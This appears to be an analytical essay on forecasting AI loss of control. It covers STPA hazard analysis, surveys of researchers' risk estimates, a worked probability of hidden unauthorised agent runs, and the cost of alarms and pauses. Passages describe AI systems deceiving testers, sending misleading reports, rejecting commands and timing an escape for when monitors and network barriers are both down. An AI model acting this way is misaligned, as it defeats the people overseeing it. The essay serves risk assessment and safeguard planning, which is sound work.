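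STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands, how the commands take effect and what information comes back. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed or at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for reasons these errors could happen.

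In July 2026, OpenAI ended a pause in testing too soon, resuming tests two days after it took a compromised service offline. An investigation that looked only for broken parts might have stopped at the compromised service. An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) would also examine what the people in charge wrongly believed about the system.

Barrett and colleagues give many such reasons for AI. People may react too slowly, underestimate what a model can do, or depend on it too much to switch it off. They may also relax the rules after a safe period that was only luck, as NASA did with its seals. The AI may also model the people controlling it. It could then behave well during tests, send back misleading information, or reject a command by treating the person who gave it as an impostor.

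Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the method on an imaginary AI agent that an intelligence agency uses to search chats for bomb threats. The analysis was straightforward to carry out, but that doesn't show it would have predicted a real failure. The method covers people directly controlling one system in use, and leaves out interactions among several agents and AI that improves itself. Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with other methods, and they consider it an open question whether it would work for AI far more capable than people. It produces no probabilities. Its main use for a forecaster is to suggest what to track, such as the time between a warning and successfully stopping the system.

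### When the component can plan

Event trees, fault trees and STPA can still help people find ways for an AI agent to escape control, but the usual step from failure rates to a probability no longer works. Suppose a monitor is down 1% of the time and a network barrier is open 1% of the time, independently of each other and from hour to hour. A random fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring when both safeguards are down. An agent that can see their status can wait for such an hour, which comes about once every 14 months on average. The chance of at least one within two years is 83%.

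Nuclear engineers have not solved this problem either. The NRC notes that published uncertainty ranges for core damage typically leave out security scenarios, in which someone intends harm. A developer could still use an event tree if it replaced the random failure rates with results from the isolated tests suggested earlier. In those tests, its best model would attack each safeguard separately and then all of them together. The resulting probabilities would hold only for agents that plan no better than the tested model, and only if that model had used its full ability in the test.

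## Combining the evidence into a dated probability

If developers published how often their best models defeat their own safeguards in isolated tests, forecasters of loss of control would have one of the numbers they most need. Until developers do, forecasters have to estimate that number by judgement, so it matters how accurate people's judgements about AI have been so far.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

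Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round, from December 2024. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10%, and the average was 18%. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the average 16%.

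The spread of researchers' estimates is more informative than the median. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) adds that only about 10% of the researchers invited by AI Impacts replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

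Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, and the average answer was 50.5% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Most people who attend an evening on AI risk already worry about it. AI researchers may be biased in the other direction, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them know little about the basic concepts of AI safety.

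The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will occur by 2031. Multiplying the medians suggests a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by then.

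The experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years depended on how fast AI improves. With slow progress until 2030, the median was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. A separate panel of more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years unless people add safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

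None of these is a probability of loss of control by a given date. The AI Impacts question comes closest because it asks about permanent disempowerment, the strict form of the event, but it has no deadline. The panel questions have deadlines but measure deaths and financial damage. Criminals could use AI to do $100 billion of damage while people keep full control of the AI, and agents could run unnoticed for months without hurting anyone. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His forecast can't be scored because it includes neither a numerical probability nor a date.

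### Forecasts of capability have been too low

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

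Across all the resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a program that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. Large crowds do better in many fields. A study of about a million resolved questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

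The most recent scoring of AI forecasts, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), also found that most forecasters expected too little progress. It compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low as well. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, which the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey had expected around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result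 when Todd wrote.

Forecasts went out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

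Todd's scoring is biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. He published in October, when a forecast for the end of December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His prediction of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. The misses also aren't independent. If AI research speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all fail together, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence than one.

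### Whether a good record carries over to control

The 2022 tournament does not support giving more weight to forecasts about control from people who were right about benchmarks. When the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by accuracy on the resolved questions, the most and least accurate did not hold noticeably different views on long-term risk, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. The test is weak, because the resolved questions also covered topics such as the price of hydrogen, and nobody yet knows which long-term views are right.

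A small pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute shows more precisely where the two kinds of judgement differ. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Most of this disagreement about capability disappeared when both groups assumed that AI had outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, with the figures becoming 20.5% and 18%.

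It did not do the same for the consequences. On four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving of world energy use in a year, the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. Assuming that progress had tripled, or even increased tenfold, did not close the gap. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such extremes. The figures come from only 18 people, so they are imprecise, but a gap of more than 36-fold is hard to attribute to chance.

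A forecaster should use the track record of past capability forecasts to correct only the capability part of a new forecast. If nearly everyone has expected AI skills to arrive later than they did, the estimated date at which agents could hide from their developer should probably be earlier. How often agents would hide and how long people would take to notice are separate questions, and almost nobody has a track record of forecasting them.

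In one survey, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, made predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. They gave a 65% chance of a higher rating for model autonomy, which covers skills such as avoiding shutdown, but only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised both ratings.

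AI systems can now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a tournament that summer, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that this success may not extend to the conditional questions that decisions depend on, such as how much a safeguard would change a risk. A misaligned model would also have a reason to understate how likely models are to escape control.

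### A worked forecast

This example uses the question about hidden agents proposed at the start: will agents at one of four large developers run unauthorised for 30 days before anyone discovers them? A run counts if it begins by 31 December 2027, which keeps the arithmetic short. Every input below is illustrative.

The forecaster first spreads probability over the date when agents become able to do this. Say there is a 60% chance that it happens in the middle of 2027, leaving six months of the year, a 25% chance that it happens two months before the year ends, and a 15% chance that it happens later. The forecaster then needs a hazard, here the monthly chance that a qualifying run begins once agents are able. If wᵢ is the weight on each date, mᵢ the months remaining and h the hazard, the probability is

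P = Σ wᵢ × (1 − (1 − h)^mᵢ)

With a hazard of 3% a month, this gives

P = 0.60 × (1 − 0.97⁶) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.97²) + 0.15 × 0 = 0.100 + 0.015 = 11.5%

With a hazard of 10%, the same calculation gives 33%. The table also shows a slower and a faster forecast for capability. The slower one gives a 30% chance that agents become able in mid-2027, 25% two months before the end of the year, and 45% later. The faster one assumes they are certain to be able by 1 March, about when Cotra expects it.

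| When agents become able | Hazard of 1% a month | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 2.3% | 6.5% | 19% |
| As in the example | 4.0% | 11.5% | 33% |
| Certainly by 1 March | 9.6% | 26% | 65% |

Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the answer by about four, and going from left to right multiplies it by seven or eight, though the range from 1% to 10% isn't especially wide. Judging by the 2026 record, there are about 0.75 clusters of unauthorised action a month. For a monthly hazard of 3%, one cluster in 25 would have to turn into a hidden run of 30 days, and for 10%, about one in seven or eight would. None of the three known clusters clearly did so, which leaves any share up to 63% plausible and the monthly hazard anywhere between zero and 47%.

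Forecasters have dozens of measurements to draw on when they debate the rows of this table, but almost none to help them choose a column. Most of the debate is about the rows, perhaps because more evidence is available there.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

If a forecaster splits the hazard into steps, each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that some agents try to run in secret, a 30% chance that live monitoring misses the start, and a 50% chance that nobody notices in the following 30 days. These multiply to 3%, but the 50% is an average over all secret runs, including clumsy ones that a monitor would catch on the first day. The runs that monitoring misses are the skilful ones or those in places nobody watches. If 90% of those stay hidden for the 30 days, the hazard is 5.4% and the forecast for 2027 rises from 11.5%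 to about 20%.

Counting the same evidence more than once raises the estimate more. The attack on Hugging Face appears in the incident record, in METR's thinking, in Cotra's forecast and in what experts have said since September. If the attack triples the odds of a high hazard relative to a low one, a forecaster who started at 10% should move to 25%. Someone who treats the four appearances as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 81 and ends up at 90%. Before adding a new item, a forecaster can check for this by asking whether it would exist if the last one had never happened.

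Other technologies' records can outweigh the AI record simply because they are so long. For example, if there were one hidden run in 50 company-months of AI use and five comparable break-ins by human hackers in 5,000 company-months, pooling the two would give a rate of 0.12% a month. That is close to the hackers' rate of 0.1%, even though the AI rate is 2%. Discounting the hackers' record, as with the Shuttle managers' estimate, avoids this. If its 5,000 months count as 50, and its five break-ins are scaled down in proportion, the pooled rate is about 1%. The figure of 50 is a judgement, but stating it lets critics dispute it.

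The hardest error to avoid is forgetting that people respond to warnings. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel put a low probability on mass deaths because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. A reader's comment on Hanania points out that a low forecast may therefore already include the regulation that its users then decide they don't need. Suppose a developer would face a hazard of 10% if it changed nothing, but there is an even chance that the forecast itself prompts it to cut the hazard to 3%. The overall probability is then 22%, halfway between 33% if the developer changes nothing and 11.5% if it makes the cut. A developer deciding whether to act needs to see both of those figures, because the 22% already includes an even chance that it will act.

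### Scoring forecasts and changing them

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. If f is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

B = (f − o)²

and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute now also converts the score to a scale on which constant guesses of 50% earn 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains.

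The survey of predictions for 2025 asked participants to forecast OpenAI's official risk ratings for autonomy, for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and for cybersecurity, where they gave a 60% chance to a rise that did happen. The three median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.12, 0.49 and 0.16. The average is just under 0.26, marginally worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company prove very little, but participants who were good at predicting benchmarks did no better than chance on these ratings.

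It can take dozens of questions to show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose one consistently says 11.5% and the other says 33%. The gap between their average scores would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 35 independent questions if the first is right and about 77 if the second is right. To collect that many, they would have to forecast smaller things that bear on the hazard, such as how many planted deployments an audit will find or how well the next model will control what it writes in its reasoning.

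Forecasters should also write down beforehand which results would change their minds, and by how much, because this makes inconvenient results harder to explain away. Suppose a forecaster considers hazards of 3% and 10% equally likely, which gives 22% for 2027. Before capability arrives, auditors will search a company's logs for planted mock deployments. The forecaster writes the following table before the search, again with invented figures.

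| Share of planted deployments found | Chance of this if the hazard is 10% | Chance of this if the hazard is 3% | New forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under half | 45% | 15% | 28% |
| Half to nine-tenths | 40% | 40% | 22% |
| Over nine-tenths | 15% | 45% | 17% |

The new forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the present 22%, as they must. A forecaster who expects every possible result to raise the probability should raise it now. In the table, even a very bad result from one audit adds only between five and six percentage points, because failing to find planted deployments is modest evidence about what real agents will try.

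### Lead times

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be less of a problem than working out how to use them. A first step is to account for how long a safeguard takes to build. Suppose better monitoring takes nine months. If a company begins on 1 January 2027, the monitoring will be ready on 1 October. In the example with a 3% hazard, 5.2 of the 11.5 percentage points of risk fall before that date, so even perfect monitoring could remove only a little over half of the year's risk. If the company waits until July, when agents are demonstrably able to hide, the monitoring will be ready in April 2028, too late to remove any of the 2027 risk.

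European rules already allow for this kind of planning. The European Commission describes the European Union's Code of Practice as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of the most advanced models estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and collective forecasts, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also describe the safeguards each tier would require. A regulator can use this information to compare when the danger is expected with when the safeguards will be ready.

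The weakness is that each company defines its own tiers and can redefine them. Participants in the survey for 2025 had also forecast OpenAI's persuasion rating, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. A developer that changes its tiers should keep reporting against the old ones until the forecasts on them come due.

Governments also act in ways that forecasters don't anticipate. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't resolve the question, because the models had already been released.

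In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes building in lead time by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In 2026, 68 days passed between the first message among OpenAI's agents and the alert of 19 July, and METR's researchers spent 77 days on their assessment at Anthropic. Both periods were longer than 60 days but shorter than 90. Testers who are actively looking should be faster than OpenAI's staff were, though, so 60 days might be enough to find a similar problem.

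EleutherAI roughly estimated that a known kind of misbehaviour halves in about four months. At that rate, a 60-day wait would remove about 29% of it and a 90-day wait about 40%, so the proposal makes most sense if the wait can be extended when testers find a problem. A company that waits alone would also lose ground to its rivals, whose time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in the meantime at the current pace.

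### False alarms and missed ones

Whether a given probability justifies action depends on what the action costs. Suppose the monitoring costs $200 million and would prevent half of all hidden runs, and that one hidden run in ten would end in $30 billion of damage, the cost of the cheapest severe scenario in Apollo's playbook. If p is the chance of a hidden run, the monitoring pays for itself when

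p × 0.5 × 0.1 × $30 billion > $200 million

which means when p is above 13%. The forecast of 11.5% falls just short and the forecast of 33% is far above, so in this case the unmeasured hazard decides the matter. At ten times the damage, the threshold drops to 1.3% and the dispute about the hazard no longer affects the decision. It is worth checking which of these situations one is in before paying for a more precise forecast.

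The same comparison applies to alarms, on a shorter timescale. If an unnecessary pause costs $100 million and carrying on through a real problem costs $5 billion, a company should pause whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 2%. Suppose something is seriously wrong in one week out of 100, and a monitor raises the alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. Only about 15% of its alarms are real, but that is still above 2%, so the company should pause every time. However, staff will see five or six false alarms for each real one, and after a few months somebody will advise that the test can continue, as OpenAI's on-call team did in June.

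A second check can make the rule bearable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a real problem when both fire is about 77%. When only the first fires, the chance drops to about 1.9%, just under the threshold, and work can resume. Most pauses would then last only as long as the second check takes.
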